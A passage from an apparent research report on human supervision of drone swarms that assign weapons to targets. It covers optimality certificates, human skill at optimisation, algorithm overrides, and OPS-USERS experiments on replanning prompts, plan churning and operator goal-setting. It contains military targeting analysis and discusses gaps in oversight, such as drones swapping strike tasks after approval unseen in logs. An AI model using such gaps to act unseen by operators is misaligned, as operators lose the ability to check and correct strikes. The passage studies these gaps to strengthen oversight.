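A certificate of optimality is extra information that lets someone confirm a plan is the best one without repeating the search. When each drone takes one target and each target gets one drone, a list of numbers called dual variables can serve as the certificate.

In the radar example, the proposed plan sends A to the radar, B to the mortar and C to the truck, for a total of 12.8. Suppose the planner also supplies a price for each target: 3.0 for the radar, 0 for the mortar and 0.5 for the truck. The drones' profits, calculated as in the auction, are then:

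| | Radar (price 3.0) | Mortar (price 0) | Truck (price 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 8.0 − 3.0 = **5.0** | 4.2 − 0 = 4.2 | 2.7 − 0.5 = 2.2 |
| Drone B | 5.0 − 3.0 = 2.0 | 2.4 − 0 = **2.4** | 2.7 − 0.5 = 2.2 |
| Drone C | 4.0 − 3.0 = 1.0 | 1.2 − 0 = 1.2 | 2.4 − 0.5 = **1.9** |

The bold figures mark the proposed plan, and each is the largest in its row, which is enough to prove the plan is best. Every possible plan uses each target exactly once, so its total score is the sum of its three profits plus the three prices, which always add up to 3.5. The profits can never add up to more than the three row maxima, 5.0 + 2.4 + 1.9 = 9.3. No plan can score more than 9.3 + 3.5 = 12.8, which is what this plan scores. The proof takes six comparisons and doesn't require scoring the other five plans. It is valid wherever the prices came from. If they are badly chosen, the best plan may fail the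 check, but an inferior plan still cannot pass it.

A person can also use the same table to spot a worse plan. If the planner had proposed the truck for B and the mortar for C, B's profit would be 2.2 instead of 2.4, and C's would be 1.2 instead of 1.9. The two shortfalls add up to 0.9, which is exactly the difference between that plan's total of 11.9 and the best total.

The auction in the previous section ended with rough prices of 3.9, 1.1 and 1.3, which prove slightly less than exact prices would. At those prices, B would earn 1.3 from the mortar and 1.4 from the truck, so the mortar is not quite its best choice. The prices therefore prove only that no plan can score above 12.9. The difference of 0.1 between this limit and the plan's actual score is called the gap.

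For 20 drones and 20 targets, the check takes 400 subtractions and 380 comparisons. A person making one comparison a second would need more than six minutes for the comparisons alone, while a computer needs a tiny fraction of a second for the whole check. The certificate is still useful for oversight because a short program from a different supplier can do the checking, so the operator doesn't have to trust the planner's search. That program needs every score in the table, including any stored on board the drones.

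### Why the general problem offers only bounds and gaps

The price proof works because the score of each pairing is fixed. In the weapon-target problem, the score depends on which drones attack the same target, so a solver has to score each possible set of drones. Prices still give a limit that no plan can beat, but the limit may allow fractional assignments and so be better than any actual plan. The solver then has to close the gap by splitting the problem into cases. The certificate becomes a list of these cases, which grows exponentially in bad instances.

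In the two-target example, the solver ruled out every placement of A and B except A on target 1 and B on target 2. For that placement, letting C attack both targets at once gives a lower limit of 1.00 + 1.44 = 2.44. The solver then has a plan that leaves 3.40 and a proof that no plan leaves less than 2.44, a gap of 0.96, or 28 per cent of the plan's score. The gap falls to zero once the solver has tried C on each target separately. An operator who stopped the solver before that step would have had the best plan but could not have known it was the best.

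The gap between a plan's score and a bound on the best possible score tells an operator far more than the score alone. In *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for the Weapon-Target Assignment Problem*, Ahuja and colleagues pointed out that without exact methods, nobody could estimate how good the existing heuristics' plans were. They supplied methods for calculating such bounds and reported almost optimal plans for up to 200 weapons and 200 targets within a few seconds.

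The operator also has to know which objective function the optimality gap refers to. Kline (2017) observes in *Real-Time Heuristic Algorithms for the Static Weapon-Target Assignment Problem* that many methods transform the objective function into one that is easier to solve, so their final plans are rarely optimal. A planner could therefore report a gap of zero for the transformed function even though a better plan exists under the original.

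### How well people solve such problems unaided

People are good at the travelling-salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of points. MacGregor and Ormerod (1996), in *Human performance on the traveling salesman problem*, gave people maps with 10 points in one experiment and 20 in another. The best tours were on average within 0.75 per cent of the shortest possible. Typical performance is weaker. When later participants solved the same problems without being allowed to backtrack, their tours averaged 2.7 per cent above the shortest with 10 points and 8.2 per cent with 20.

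People evidently solve traveling salesperson problems without working through the possible tours. In *Human Performance on Visually Presented Traveling Salesperson Problems*, solution times for maps of 10 to 120 points grew roughly in proportion to the number of points, whereas the number of possible tours grows much faster. MacGregor and Ormerod tested whether difficulty depends on the number of points inside the outer boundary rather than the total, as might be expected if people start from the outline and work the inner points into it.

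Vehicle routing adds several vehicles, each with limited capacity, which makes it more like dividing tasks among drones. *New Publication*, an announcement by the German university KU, reports that in a laboratory experiment by Fontaine, Taube and Minner, people's solutions fell on average between those of classical routing heuristics, and that clustered customers made the problem harder.

This does not show that an operator can check an allocation plan by eye. On a flat map with straight-line distances, a tour that crosses itself is never the shortest, so anyone who spots a crossing has found an error. In a weapon-target plan, crossing lines are not a sign of error, because the score depends on target values and kill probabilities, which the lines do not show. Drawing a good tour is also a different skill from judging someone else's. A person whose own tours are usually 8 per cent too long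 has no obvious way to recognise that a computed one is 3 per cent too long.

### Finding the faults in a computed plan

Scott, Lesh and Klau (2001), in *Investigating Human-Computer Optimization*, came closer to testing this directly. The three participants were software professionals and graduate students who had used the system for at least eight hours. They each examined computed delivery schedules on a tabletop display. Each schedule assigned 100 customers to trucks, within limits on truck capacity and delivery times.

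In one task, the participants had to mark the customers who could take part in an improvement, meaning a reassignment of two or three customers that would lower the total cost. They decided for themselves when they had finished. Ten schedules contained 1,000 customers, of whom 109 were correct answers:

| Participant | Customers marked | Correct | Correct if marked at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 | 9 | about 6 |
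| 2 | 94 | 18 | about 10 |
| 3 | 284 | 26 | about 31 |

On average, the three participants found 16 per cent of the customers worth moving. Two did better than chance, and one did slightly worse. One called the task "brutal", and another said that finding the best customer to move was what the computer was good at. The feedback after each schedule was sparse, so better training might have helped, and with so few participants the percentages are rough. But the participants were experienced users with no deadline, and they still missed most of the possible improvements.

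The same people did much better when they directed the search and left the calculations to the computer. When they marked which customers the software should try to move, the search improved 63 per cent of the schedules in two minutes, against 50 per cent for an unfocused search. All three people outperformed the unfocused search in the first 30 to 40 seconds, but only one was still ahead after two minutes. When they only decided when to stop the search, they stopped after just under a minute on average and achieved between 74 and 81 per cent of the improvement available in two minutes. A fixed rule of stopping after 60 seconds achieved 68 per cent.

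Two newcomers then completed a longer series of focusing trials after two hours of training. Their searches improved 68 per cent of the schedules, compared with 56 per cent for unfocused searches. The two often improved different schedules, which suggests that a second reviewer would help. Klau, Lesh and colleagues (2002), in *Human-Guided Tabu Search*, extended the approach to four kinds of problem and a stronger algorithm, and again found that human guidance could improve the search.

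In these experiments, a poor hint wasted only some computing time, because the software tested every suggestion before changing the schedule. An operator who approves or rejects a finished plan has no such protection unless the ground station can recompute the plan with the operator's change and show any resulting loss in performance.

### Workers who override the software

Businesses have given workers computed plans for years, and their records show what happens when people depart from them. In a student project at MIT, Li and Phillips compared planned and actual stop orders on 55,525 delivery routes of a soft-drink company. Drivers changed the order on 75 per cent of the routes (80 per cent in the United States and 46 per cent in Mexico). Measured in straight lines between stops, the changed routes were 2.6 per cent longer than planned (1.7 per cent in the United States and 12.1 per cent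 in Mexico). Li and Phillips concluded that the deviations added no economic value, but their evidence supports only the narrower claim that the changed routes were longer. If a plan is already close to the shortest, almost any change will lengthen it, and distance does not reflect the benefit of arriving when a shop is open.

Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul (2025), in *Human Agency in Last Mile Delivery*, studied couriers in Shanghai, using data on 1.4 million packages. They computed the fastest remaining route at each stop and found that couriers chose the next stop on that route 47 per cent of the time. The share was 65 per cent with two packages left and below 30 per cent with 14 or more. Couriers preferred nearby stops even when a longer first leg would have saved time later. The predicted travel time of their routes exceeded the computed optimum by 91 per cent on average and by 54 per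 cent at the median.

These may not have been overrides, because the researchers did not know what navigation software the couriers had. The estimated loss also depends on a model of travel speeds that explained about 60 per cent of the variation in new data. Still, the actual journeys took even longer than predicted, which counts against the idea that couriers were using better knowledge of the traffic.

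At Alibaba's warehouses, workers departed from the software's packing instructions for 5.8 per cent of packages, which slowed packing. Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*, found that workers did this either because they knew something the algorithm did not and had a better solution, or because they were unwilling or unable to follow a complicated instruction exactly. The researchers then built an algorithm that predicted when workers would switch to a larger box and adjusted the instructions beforehand. In a randomised trial, switching fell from 29.5 to 23.8 per cent of the packages the algorithm had singled out, and the average packing time for those packages fell by 4.5 per cent. The workers' overrides had contained information about what they could do, even though the overrides slowed packing on average.

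Other cases are more favourable to people. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul cite a field experiment by Kawaguchi in which vending-machine staff often ignored recommended product choices without getting worse results. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) tested allocation itself in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*. They randomly gave analysts at Peru's environmental enforcement agency case lists drawn up by either managers or an algorithm. Replacing the managers with the algorithm lowered the share of cases completed on time by 5 percentage points.

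People improved on the software when they had information it lacked. The managers in Peru knew their staff, and the packers at Alibaba handled the items. People tended to make things worse when they replaced a calculation over the whole route with a simple preference, such as going to the nearest stop. A swarm operator usually sees the battlefield through the same sensors and estimates as the planner, and so has less of the independent knowledge that made some of these overrides worthwhile.

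### Whether an approval without verification is empty

An operator's approval is supposed to make a bad plan less likely to go ahead. This works only if the operator can recognize at least some bad plans and would refuse them. But an operator cannot see whether a complex plan is the best available. On this argument, approval only determines who is blamed if the plan goes wrong.

The arithmetic supports the first part of the argument. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 plans are bad. Approving them all, or rejecting some at random, leaves 5 per cent of the approved plans bad. If the operator instead catches 20 of the 50 bad plans and wrongly rejects 19 of the 950 good ones, 30 of the 961 approved plans are bad, or 3.1 per cent. The operator rejects about one good plan for each bad plan caught. How much approval indicates about a plan's quality depends on the difference between the rejection rates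 for bad and good plans, and there is no difference if the operator cannot tell them apart.

Arguably, an operator need not prove that a plan is optimal, only catch plans that are unlawful, that the drones cannot carry out, or that serve the wrong goal. A building inspector similarly checks that a design is safe and meets the code, not that it is the cheapest possible. Wasting a little fuel or destroying slightly less target value is far less serious than striking an ambulance. Software can report how far a plan falls short of the best one and check the batteries, which frees the operator to examine the targets and the goal.

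This reply refutes the general claim that approval is meaningless, because an operator who knows that a ceasefire began five minutes ago can rightly stop a plan without understanding its mathematics. It also fits Scott and colleagues' observation that participants were better at directing effort than at finding faults in a finished schedule. But it assumes that the important errors are visible in the plan, and many are not.

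The most serious errors are wrong inputs that yield a plausible plan. Suppose the radar lies at the edge of drone A's range and A's battery reading is out of date, so that its real chance against the radar is 0.3 instead of the 0.8 the planner uses. The planner sends A to the radar, B to the mortar and C to the truck. The plan looks sensible, with the strongest drone on the most valuable target, and nothing on the screen shows the error. The plan breaks no rule, serves the commander's goal, and passes both the feasibility check and the price check, which rely on the same battery reading. With the correct figure, the plan scores 7.8. Sending A to the mortar and B to the radar would score 11.6, so the outdated reading loses about a third of the achievable value.

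The operator here needs information from outside the planner, not more time to study the plan. This could be a fresh battery reading, a second estimate from a different sensor, or a record of how often drones with that reading have failed to complete their tasks. The operator also needs outside information to catch a misidentified target. If the display shows only a truck symbol, the operator can confirm only that the plan attacks a truck, but with the camera image they may notice the red cross on its roof.

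Omissions are also hard to see. If the sensors missed a second mortar, the plan does not show it, but looks complete because it covers every target on the map. An operator who knows the area might still wonder why there is only one mortar.

The operator would also miss a small, consistent bias. If the formula slightly undervalues drones, each plan may use one more drone than the commander would have wanted and still look reasonable. Someone would notice the loss only by comparing a hundred missions and finding that the unit was running out of drones too soon, after the operator had approved every plan.

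## Experiments on how often the plan changes

The planner computes new plans throughout a mission because targets move, tasks appear and vehicles run low on fuel. An operator who has just checked one plan may be given another within a minute. Researchers at MIT studied how often the software should prompt operators to review a new plan. They used the simulation introduced earlier, OPS-USERS (Onboard Planning System for UxVs Supporting Expeditionary Reconnaissance and Surveillance), where UxV means an unmanned vehicle of any type.

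### The OPS-USERS test bed

*The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, by Cummings, How and colleagues, gives the fullest description. One person supervised a rotary-wing drone, a fixed-wing drone, an unmanned boat and an armed drone. The vehicles had to find moving targets, track them and destroy the hostile ones. The enemy could not shoot the vehicles down, and the planner assumed they were in working order and would carry out their tasks as scheduled.

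There were four kinds of task. The operator could create a search task by right-clicking on the map and setting a priority and a time window. The software created tracking tasks, and after each visit to a target it scheduled the next one based on how quickly the target's position would become uncertain. When the operator marked a target as hostile, a strike task appeared, and the armed drone followed the target until the operator approved the launch. The software handled refuelling by itself.

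A vehicle with time to spare before its next task could circle or search. When it searched, it followed a map of where unfound targets were likely to be, but it planned only four waypoints ahead, because longer paths took too much computing. It could therefore neglect a promising area far away, and the operator's search tasks were meant to correct this.

Planning had two layers. A central planner in the ground station worked out which tasks the fleet could take on, and the operator approved the list. The vehicles then used the consensus-based bundle algorithm to divide the listed tasks among themselves. They ran a planning cycle every second, and a plan for four vehicles and ten tasks took less than a second to compute.

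The main screen showed a map, a timeline, a graph of the planner's performance and a chat box, through which a simulated command centre sent intelligence, permission to fire and questions about the mission. The replan button flashed only when the planner predicted an improvement of at least 10 per cent. In the later version that Clare and colleagues used, the threshold was 5 per cent.

The button opened the comparison screen described earlier, which drew each schedule as a shape: grey for the current one, green for the proposed one and blue for the working copy. A shape with more colour meant a better schedule. A task that the operator dragged into the working copy popped back out if time, fuel or higher priorities ruled it out. The operator could then accept the working or the proposed schedule, or cancel and keep the current one. The shapes did not show which vehicle would do which task.

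### Prompts every 30, 45 or 120 seconds

Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, varied how often the software prompted participants for a decision. After about half an hour of training, thirty-one people each flew three ten-minute missions in random order, with prompts every 30 seconds in one, every 45 in another and every 120 in the third. The planner could find an improvement about every ten seconds, so the software held new plans back until the next prompt was due. Participants could also open the comparison screen whenever they liked.

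Rapid replanning raised operators' workload and lowered the performance of the whole system. About 35 per cent of participants said in surveys the planner frustrated them.

The researchers had told participants to look at the new plan at each prompt, but only nine of the 31 did so consistently. The others ignored the prompts or followed only some of them. Participants who ignored the prompts and replanned rapidly made more work for themselves and kept the vehicles from operating at full capacity. The nine who followed the prompts performed significantly better than the rest.

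This does not show that following prompts makes someone a better operator, because the participants sorted themselves into these groups. The nine played more video games than average and had no military experience, while participants with a military background tended to have negative attitudes towards unmanned vehicles. The best results therefore came from the people least like the intended users. This is hard to reconcile with the finding, mentioned earlier, that military experience made no difference to performance on this system.

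To find out what a human added, Cummings, How and their co-authors compared the nine with one person who played an obedient operator in 27 missions. This person opened the comparison screen at every prompt, accepted every proposal, usually within half a second, and never created a search task unprompted. The nine changed about 30 per cent of the proposed plans. They found at least 20 per cent more targets than the obedient operator at every prompt interval, and up to 50 per cent more. They also searched up to 30 per cent more area with prompts every 30 or 45 seconds, but no more with prompts every 120 seconds. They destroyed no more hostile targets, and Cummings and colleagues detected no human contribution to tracking, which the planner maintained 79 to 99 per cent of the time.

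The comparison favors human review in two ways. The nine were the best performers, and their results don't show what the other 22 contributed. The obedient operator also added no search tasks of their own, so the extra targets may have come from sending vehicles to neglected areas rather than from correcting proposed schedules. This would agree with the delivery-schedule experiments in the previous section, in which people were better at directing a search than at finding faults in its result.

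The obedient operator's vehicles covered more ground as the interval between prompts grew, and Cummings and colleagues think the wait for approval explains this. Vehicles searched when they had no other task, and they could not receive a new tracking or strike task until the operator approved a list that contained it. With two minutes between prompts, new tasks waited at the ground station while the vehicles went on searching. A slower approval cycle therefore moved effort from tracking to searching, although nobody had decided that searching mattered more.

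### Letting operators set the interval

In *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012) let operators set the prompt interval from 1 to 360 seconds or switch the prompts off. Twenty-nine people aged 18 to 31, about a third of them with military experience, each flew three 15-minute missions. The interval started at 30 seconds in one mission, 45 in another and 120 in the third. All the participants had used the test bed before, 16 of them in an earlier experiment and the rest in a practice session the same day.

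Operators used the dial in 54 of the 87 missions, or 62 per cent. Only two people never touched it. Where they ended up depended on where they started:

| Starting interval | Operators who never changed it | Median interval over the mission | Mean interval over the mission | Mean final setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 s | 12 of 29 | 30 s | 65 s | 71 s |
| 45 s | 13 of 29 | 45 s | 70 s | 81 s |
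| 120 s | 8 of 29 | 93 s | 102 s | 94 s |

The mission averages exclude ten missions in which the operator switched the prompts off at some point. Clare and colleagues call the pattern a framing effect, meaning that people choose values closer to the first number they see. But the averages include missions in which nobody moved the dial, so some of the effect may be inertia, which matters just as much to a designer choosing a default.

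The starting interval changed the alarm setting more than it changed operators' habits. It had no significant effect on how often, on average, they opened the comparison screen, though their habits varied more after a start at 120 seconds. The interval an operator chose correlated only modestly with the rate at which they replanned (0.325), which may also explain an apparent conflict with an earlier conference paper on the adjustable prompts. *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Maere and Clare, 2010) reported that operators favoured particular intervals wherever they started.

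Operators found the fewest targets and tracked them for the smallest share of the time when the dial started at 30 seconds. They destroyed the most hostile targets when it started at 45 seconds. Area coverage did not differ. These results are hard to explain, because the starting interval changed neither the average rate of replanning nor the operators' workload, and the intervals operators chose did not correlate with any measure of performance. Frequent alerts may have distracted operators even when they did not respond. Or some missions may have been harder, since each used a different scenario. Clare and colleagues considered the scenarios similar in difficulty. They describe randomising the order of the intervals but do not mention rotating the scenarios among them.

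They also conclude that the dial let operators regulate their workload. Shorter intervals meant more work in the first experiment, but not in the second, when operators had the dial. However, the second experiment had no group without the dial, and more than half the participants had used the test bed in an earlier experiment, so practice could account for some of the change. The dial did not improve performance overall.

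The right amount of replanning also depends on the goal. Maere and Clare reported that more replanning led to more destroyed targets but worse tracking. Hart (2010), in *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, found a similar trade-off in hours-long missions that required little of the operator. Busier operators were better at searching for and destroying targets, but their activity hindered the software's tracking. Hart's participants were distracted most of the time, yet they still did far more than the mission required. Those with more video game experience destroyed fewer hostile targets, whereas in the ten-minute missions gamers had worked better with the planner. An air force that selected operators based on the short missions might choose the wrong people for long ones.

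### What the operator had approved

When operators accepted a schedule in OPS-USERS, they approved a list of tasks for the fleet. The vehicles could then swap those tasks without further approval.

Suppose the list contains a tank to follow and a wood to search. When the operator approves it, the fixed-wing drone is best placed to follow the tank and the rotary-wing drone to search the wood. A minute later the tank has turned, and the two drones swap tasks over their own radio link. The list has not changed, so the operator has nothing new to accept, and the coloured shapes could look the same as before.

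Cummings and colleagues designed the system this way so that the operator could concentrate on what the fleet should do. The vehicles were to swap tasks only when doing so did not lower the plan's overall quality, as measured by the planner's score. But two drones with the same score for a task can still differ in ways the formula leaves out, such as how loud they are or what they fly over on the way.

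A human therefore did approve the tasks, such as having the fleet follow the tank, but that approval covers the assignments only while the vehicles keep to the predicted division. With prompts 45 seconds apart, the vehicles went through about 45 planning cycles between prompts. A log entry that gives only the time of acceptance would not show any swaps made in between, so an investigator would also need the vehicles' own records.

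In the OPS-USERS experiments, only one vehicle carried missiles, so a strike could not be reassigned to another vehicle, and the operator approved the launch once the armed drone was in place. In a swarm where every drone carries a warhead, any of them might take over a strike. If the operator approves the engagement before the drones set off, the strike can also be reassigned after approval. The experiments did not include this situation, and their performance measures did not cover the number of swaps or whether operators noticed them.

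### Churning, and what stability costs

A prompt every 30 seconds may offer a much better plan or only reflect a small correction to the data. Engineers call it churning when small changes in the input make assignments flip back and forth. Bertuccelli, Choi and colleagues (2009), in *Real-Time Multi-UAV Task Assignment in Dynamic and Uncertain Environments*, warned that the bundle algorithm used in OPS-USERS can be extremely sensitive to noise in its inputs. If a sensor keeps changing its estimate of what a target is, the target's value changes too, and a planner that reacts at once follows the noise, so that in the extreme case the assignments never settle.

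The radar, mortar and truck from the first example can show this. With A on the radar and B on the mortar, the plan scores 12.8 when the mortar is worth 6. If the mortar's value rises above 10, swapping A and B gives a better score. The swap gains 0.3 points, or about 2 per cent, at a value of 11 and loses 0.3 at 9. If a sensor's readings move the value back and forth between 9 and 11, the two drones will therefore keep switching targets for a gain of only 0.3 points each time.

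Designers have three usual remedies. In the formulas, S is a plan's score, and x₀ is the plan now in force.

- With a threshold, the planner proposes a new plan x only if S(x) ≥ (1 + θ) · S(x₀). In the later version of OPS-USERS, θ was 0.05.
- With a cost per changed assignment, the planner looks for the plan that maximises S(x) − c · d(x, x₀), where d is the number of drones whose target would change and c is the cost of each change. Software can also adjust c during the mission, according to how much the plan has been changing.
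- With a freeze period, the planner makes no change until F seconds after the last one.

Suppose new estimates of the mortar's value arrive every 15 seconds: 9, 11, 9, 11, 9, 13, 13, 13. The drones start with the original plan and switch to each new plan immediately. The table gives the average score of the plan the drones are following, first if every estimate is correct and then if both estimates of 11 are errors and the true value at those moments is 9.

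| Rule | Times A and B swap | Average score, all readings correct | Average score, readings of 11 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the best plan | 5 | 15.21 | 14.86 |
| 5 per cent threshold | 1 | 15.14 | 14.94 |
| Cost of 0.2 per changed assignment | 1 | 15.14 | 14.94 |
| Cost of 0.5 per changed assignment | 0 | 14.80 | 14.60 |
| 45-second freeze | 3 | 14.95 | 14.60 |

If the readings are correct, the 5 per cent threshold lowers the score by about half a per cent and removes four of the five swaps. If the readings of 11 are wrong, the threshold raises the score because the drones do not switch in response to the errors. The calculation is biased towards constant switching because it ignores the time and battery a drone uses to turn around.

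The other settings do worse. At a cost of 0.5 per change, a swap that affects two drones has to gain more than 1.0, so the planner doesn't respond to the real rise to 13, when swapping would gain only 0.9. With the freeze, the drones switch on the first false reading and can't switch back until the freeze ends. When the mortar really becomes more important, they have just switched back and have to wait again.

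A 5 per cent threshold keeps the plan in force within 4.8 per cent of the best plan the software has found, provided the operator accepts each proposal at once. In the example, the mortar's value has to reach about 12.6 before a prompt appears, compared with 15.5 under the original 10 per cent threshold.

However, a percentage threshold becomes less sensitive as the swarm grows. If ten such groups of three drones share one planner, the total score is around 156, and the swap's gain of 0.9 is less than 0.6 per cent of that. No prompt would appear, although the swap helps the troops near that mortar as much as before. A penalty per changed assignment avoids this problem because it weighs the gain against the number of drones that have to change.

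The threshold in OPS-USERS also limited only the proposals for a new task list that the operator saw. It did not stop the vehicles from swapping tasks on an existing list, so assignments could change often while the operator saw few proposals.

Bertuccelli and colleagues suggested that constant reassignment could lead to more human error, but did not test this on operators. The MIT experiments do not settle the question either, because they varied how often the software prompted operators, not how noisy the data were or how often assignments changed.

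### Later work on replanning under supervision

More recent algorithms try to limit how much of the plan has to change. *Partial Replanning for Decentralized Dynamic Task Allocation* (Buckman, How and Choi, 2018) describes how teams of drones can respond quickly to new information by recomputing only part of their allocation. A thesis from the US Naval Postgraduate School, *Task Assignment in Variable Capacity Drone Swarms Using Dynamically Stable Matching* (2025), proposes a matching method as an alternative to auctions. In matching theory, "stable" usually means that no drone and task would both be better matched with each other than with their current partners, but such a matching can still change completely when the data change.

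Studies of human supervisors have moved to larger and rougher settings. Kaufmann, Trybula and colleagues (2022) tested a game-inspired interface and an automated mission assistant with a mixed team of robots in the Subterranean Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA. The robots explored unknown underground sites, where a failure could mean losing a robot.

In the chemical-plant simulation by Chen and colleagues, described earlier, the software replanned for one group of robots at twice the fastest prompting rate in the MIT experiments. If it replanned for all five groups that often, it produced more than 200 new sets of assignments during the mission. The operator made fewer inputs than that in total, and so could not have approved each set separately.

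None of these works repeats the comparison of 30-, 45- and 120-second prompt intervals, and it is unclear whether anyone has done so with a larger fleet, a newer planner or trained crews. The advantage of starting at 45 seconds appeared only in the count of destroyed targets, in 15-minute missions with four simulated vehicles. It is therefore a poor basis for setting the interval in a real swarm.

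## Experiments on changing assignments directly or changing the planner's goals

An operator who dislikes a plan can set one assignment by hand, such as "drone B takes the truck", and let the planner compute the rest, or change the objective function, for example by raising the truck's value, and let the planner recompute everything. Either change may affect drones and targets the operator was not thinking about.

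In the radar example, the best plan sends A to the radar, B to the mortar and C to the truck. Suppose the operator knows that B's route to the mortar crosses a village, which the formula doesn't include, and would rather send B to the truck.

| What the operator does | Drones on radar, mortar, truck | Chance of destroying each | Score at the original values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A, B, C | 0.8, 0.4, 0.8 | 12.8 |
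| Fixes B on the truck | A, C, B | 0.8, 0.2, 0.9 | 11.9 |
| Raises the truck's value from 3 to 10 | A, B, C | 0.8, 0.4, 0.8 | 12.8 |
| Raises the truck's value from 3 to 13 | A, C, B | 0.8, 0.2, 0.9 | 11.9 |

Setting drone B's assignment directly takes effect at once, but the planner then assigns drone C to the mortar, where C is half as likely to succeed as B. C's route may also cross the village, because the operator gave the planner an instruction about B but none about the village.

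Raising the truck's value changes nothing until it passes 12, and then it produces the same plan. By that point, the operator has set the truck's value above the radar's. If the enemy then shot down A and B, C would attack the truck, although the radar is the better target for it at the true values. An assignment fixed by hand can also stay in place after it stops being useful. If the enemy shot down only A while B was still fixed on the truck, C would have to attack the radar with a 0.4 chance of success, although B would have a 0.5 chance.

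### Choosing goals during a mission

Clare and colleagues tested goal changes under time pressure with thirty participants in three groups of ten. The preset group could not change the planner's formula, which rewarded assigned tasks according to priority and penalised time lost switching between them. The one-goal group could select one of the five goals at a time, and the combination group could select any number.

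The goals competed. When an operator selected area coverage, the vehicles ignored the operator's own search tasks and stopped actively tracking the targets they had found. Selecting fuel efficiency made them fly more slowly. An operator in the combination group could tick both coverage and tracking, while one in the one-goal group had to choose. Ticking all five goals gave them equal weight and so expressed no preference. The researchers offered only "on" and "off" so that a starting value would not influence operators' choices, as it later did with the dial for replanning prompts.

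Each participant flew a standard mission, with orders to track every target found and destroy the hostile ones, and a mission in which the orders changed every five minutes:

| From minute | Orders |
|---|---|
| 0 | Cover as much area as possible. Tracking has low priority. Destroy nothing. |
| 5 | Search the two southern quadrants, then track known targets. Destroy nothing. |
| 10 | Track all targets closely, then save fuel, then destroy hostile targets. |
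| 15 | Destroy all hostile targets. |

The three groups did not differ significantly in area searched, targets found, tracking time or hostile targets destroyed. With only ten people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference. But the setup favoured the adjustable planners, because the researchers chose the five goals to match the measures on which participants knew they would be judged. All three groups found more targets when the orders changed, perhaps because each new order reminded them what mattered.

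Being able to set goals did seem to help operators keep track of the situation, though the benefit of combining goals is less clear. The researchers tested this with questions in the chat window and by checking whether operators relabelled unknown targets after receiving intelligence about them. Both the combination group (p = 0.003) and the one-goal group (p = 0.019) relabelled targets more accurately than the preset group. On the chat questions, the combination group did better than the one-goal group (p = 0.013), but its lead over the preset group was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057).

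Clare (2010), in *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, reasoned that adjustable goals could reduce the mental steps needed to evaluate and select a plan. In the experiment, the groups were equally busy according to both the logs and their own ratings, but the combination group answered two chat questions faster than the preset group during the mission with changing orders, which suggests its members had some attention to spare. That group also rated its own performance and confidence highest, but was no more satisfied with the plans than the others.

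The one-goal group changed goals 28.3 times per mission on average, against 12.4 for the combination group. They made at least one change in 67 per cent of their visits to the comparison screen, against 36 per cent for the combination group. One advantage of their interface was that they found more new targets than either of the other groups in the first five minutes of the changing mission, when their orders made that the top priority.

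### Forbidden attacks and the zero weight

Three operators, all in the one-goal group, destroyed a hostile target during the first ten minutes of the changing mission, when the orders forbade it. If the interface had made no difference, the chance of all three being in that group would be about 3 per cent, and the chance of their all being in any one group about 9 per cent. This is suggestive but not strong evidence against one-goal control. Clare and colleagues could not tell whether inexperience, poor training or the design caused the errors, but thought the extra goal changes had probably created more opportunities for error.

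The planner's safeguard against unrequested attacks was to give destruction zero weight unless the operator selected it. Other unselected goals kept a small weight. If destruction had kept one too, an armed drone with no higher-scoring task would still have raised its score by attacking, and the planner might have scheduled a strike.

Each launch also needed the operator's approval, so if the software worked as designed, the three operators must have selected destruction and then approved a launch that their orders forbade. The zero weight prevented the planner from starting an attack by itself, but it could not stop an operator who had forgotten or misread the order. Stopping the operator would have required a lock outside their control, such as one that the command centre released at minute ten.

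### When the planner has to be tricked

Participants in all three groups complained about the planner. One in the preset group called it fast but not optimal. One in the one-goal group could not understand why it left tasks unassigned while vehicles seemed idle. One in the combination group thought much of the decision-making was hidden and wrote, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things." Four of the ten people in the one-goal group also complained in writing about being limited to one priority.

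The participants had about 45 minutes of training and knew little about the constraints the algorithm considered, so some of the plans they disliked may have been sound. But the complaint about tricking the planner came from a participant who had the most control available. Letting operators set the goals does not show them why the planner chose a particular plan, and an operator who wants one specific change may enter false priorities to get it, like the truck value of 13 in the example.

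Earlier work had suggested that what planners calculate can differ from what operators want. Clare and colleagues describe an experiment by Forest and colleagues in which six people planned missions for several drones in advance. Some of the interfaces let them change the weights given to target value, risk, missile use, distance and mission time. The instructions encouraged high target value and short missions. The best plans by those two measures came from an interface that did not allow weight changes. The participants said afterwards that they had also applied their own tolerance for risk.

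These results could mean that control over the weights made people worse planners, or that people were pursuing goals the score left out. The two measures cannot distinguish between these explanations. If the commander had deliberately accepted more risk, a cautious operator would be working against the order, but if the order had failed to mention risk, the same caution might be valuable. Participants gave the highest ratings to the interface with the most control and trusted its solutions more, even though measured plan quality was lower with it. The experiment had six participants and allowed up to 15 minutes for each plan, so it provides little evidence about decisions made in seconds.

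Bruni and Cummings combined the two kinds of intervention in another planning task without that time pressure. Operators set the planner's weights by ranking the criteria and could then adjust the resulting plan by hand. They performed about as well as with a more manual method but needed significantly fewer steps.

Operators may not want to think in terms of weights. Hanson and colleagues found that people planning drone routes thought more about tactical objectives than about numerical optimisation. The Playbook system by Miller and colleagues instead gave operators templates for common group tasks. It worked in an experiment, but Clare and colleagues considered prepared plays too limiting for unpredictable missions.

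### Correcting assignments when drones drop out

Losing a drone forces a new plan. Ramchurn, Fischer and colleagues (2015), in *A Study of Human-Agent Collaboration for Multi-UAV Task Allocation in Dynamic Environments*, tested this situation with 40 university participants working in pairs. Each pair used six simulated drones to look for 20 hidden targets after a simulated disaster. One person planned the flights and the other watched the video.

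The pairs flew four missions of up to ten minutes. In two, they assigned every drone by hand. In the other two, an algorithm called max-sum proposed assignments, which the pairs could change. In one mission of each kind, three drones dropped out, one at a time.

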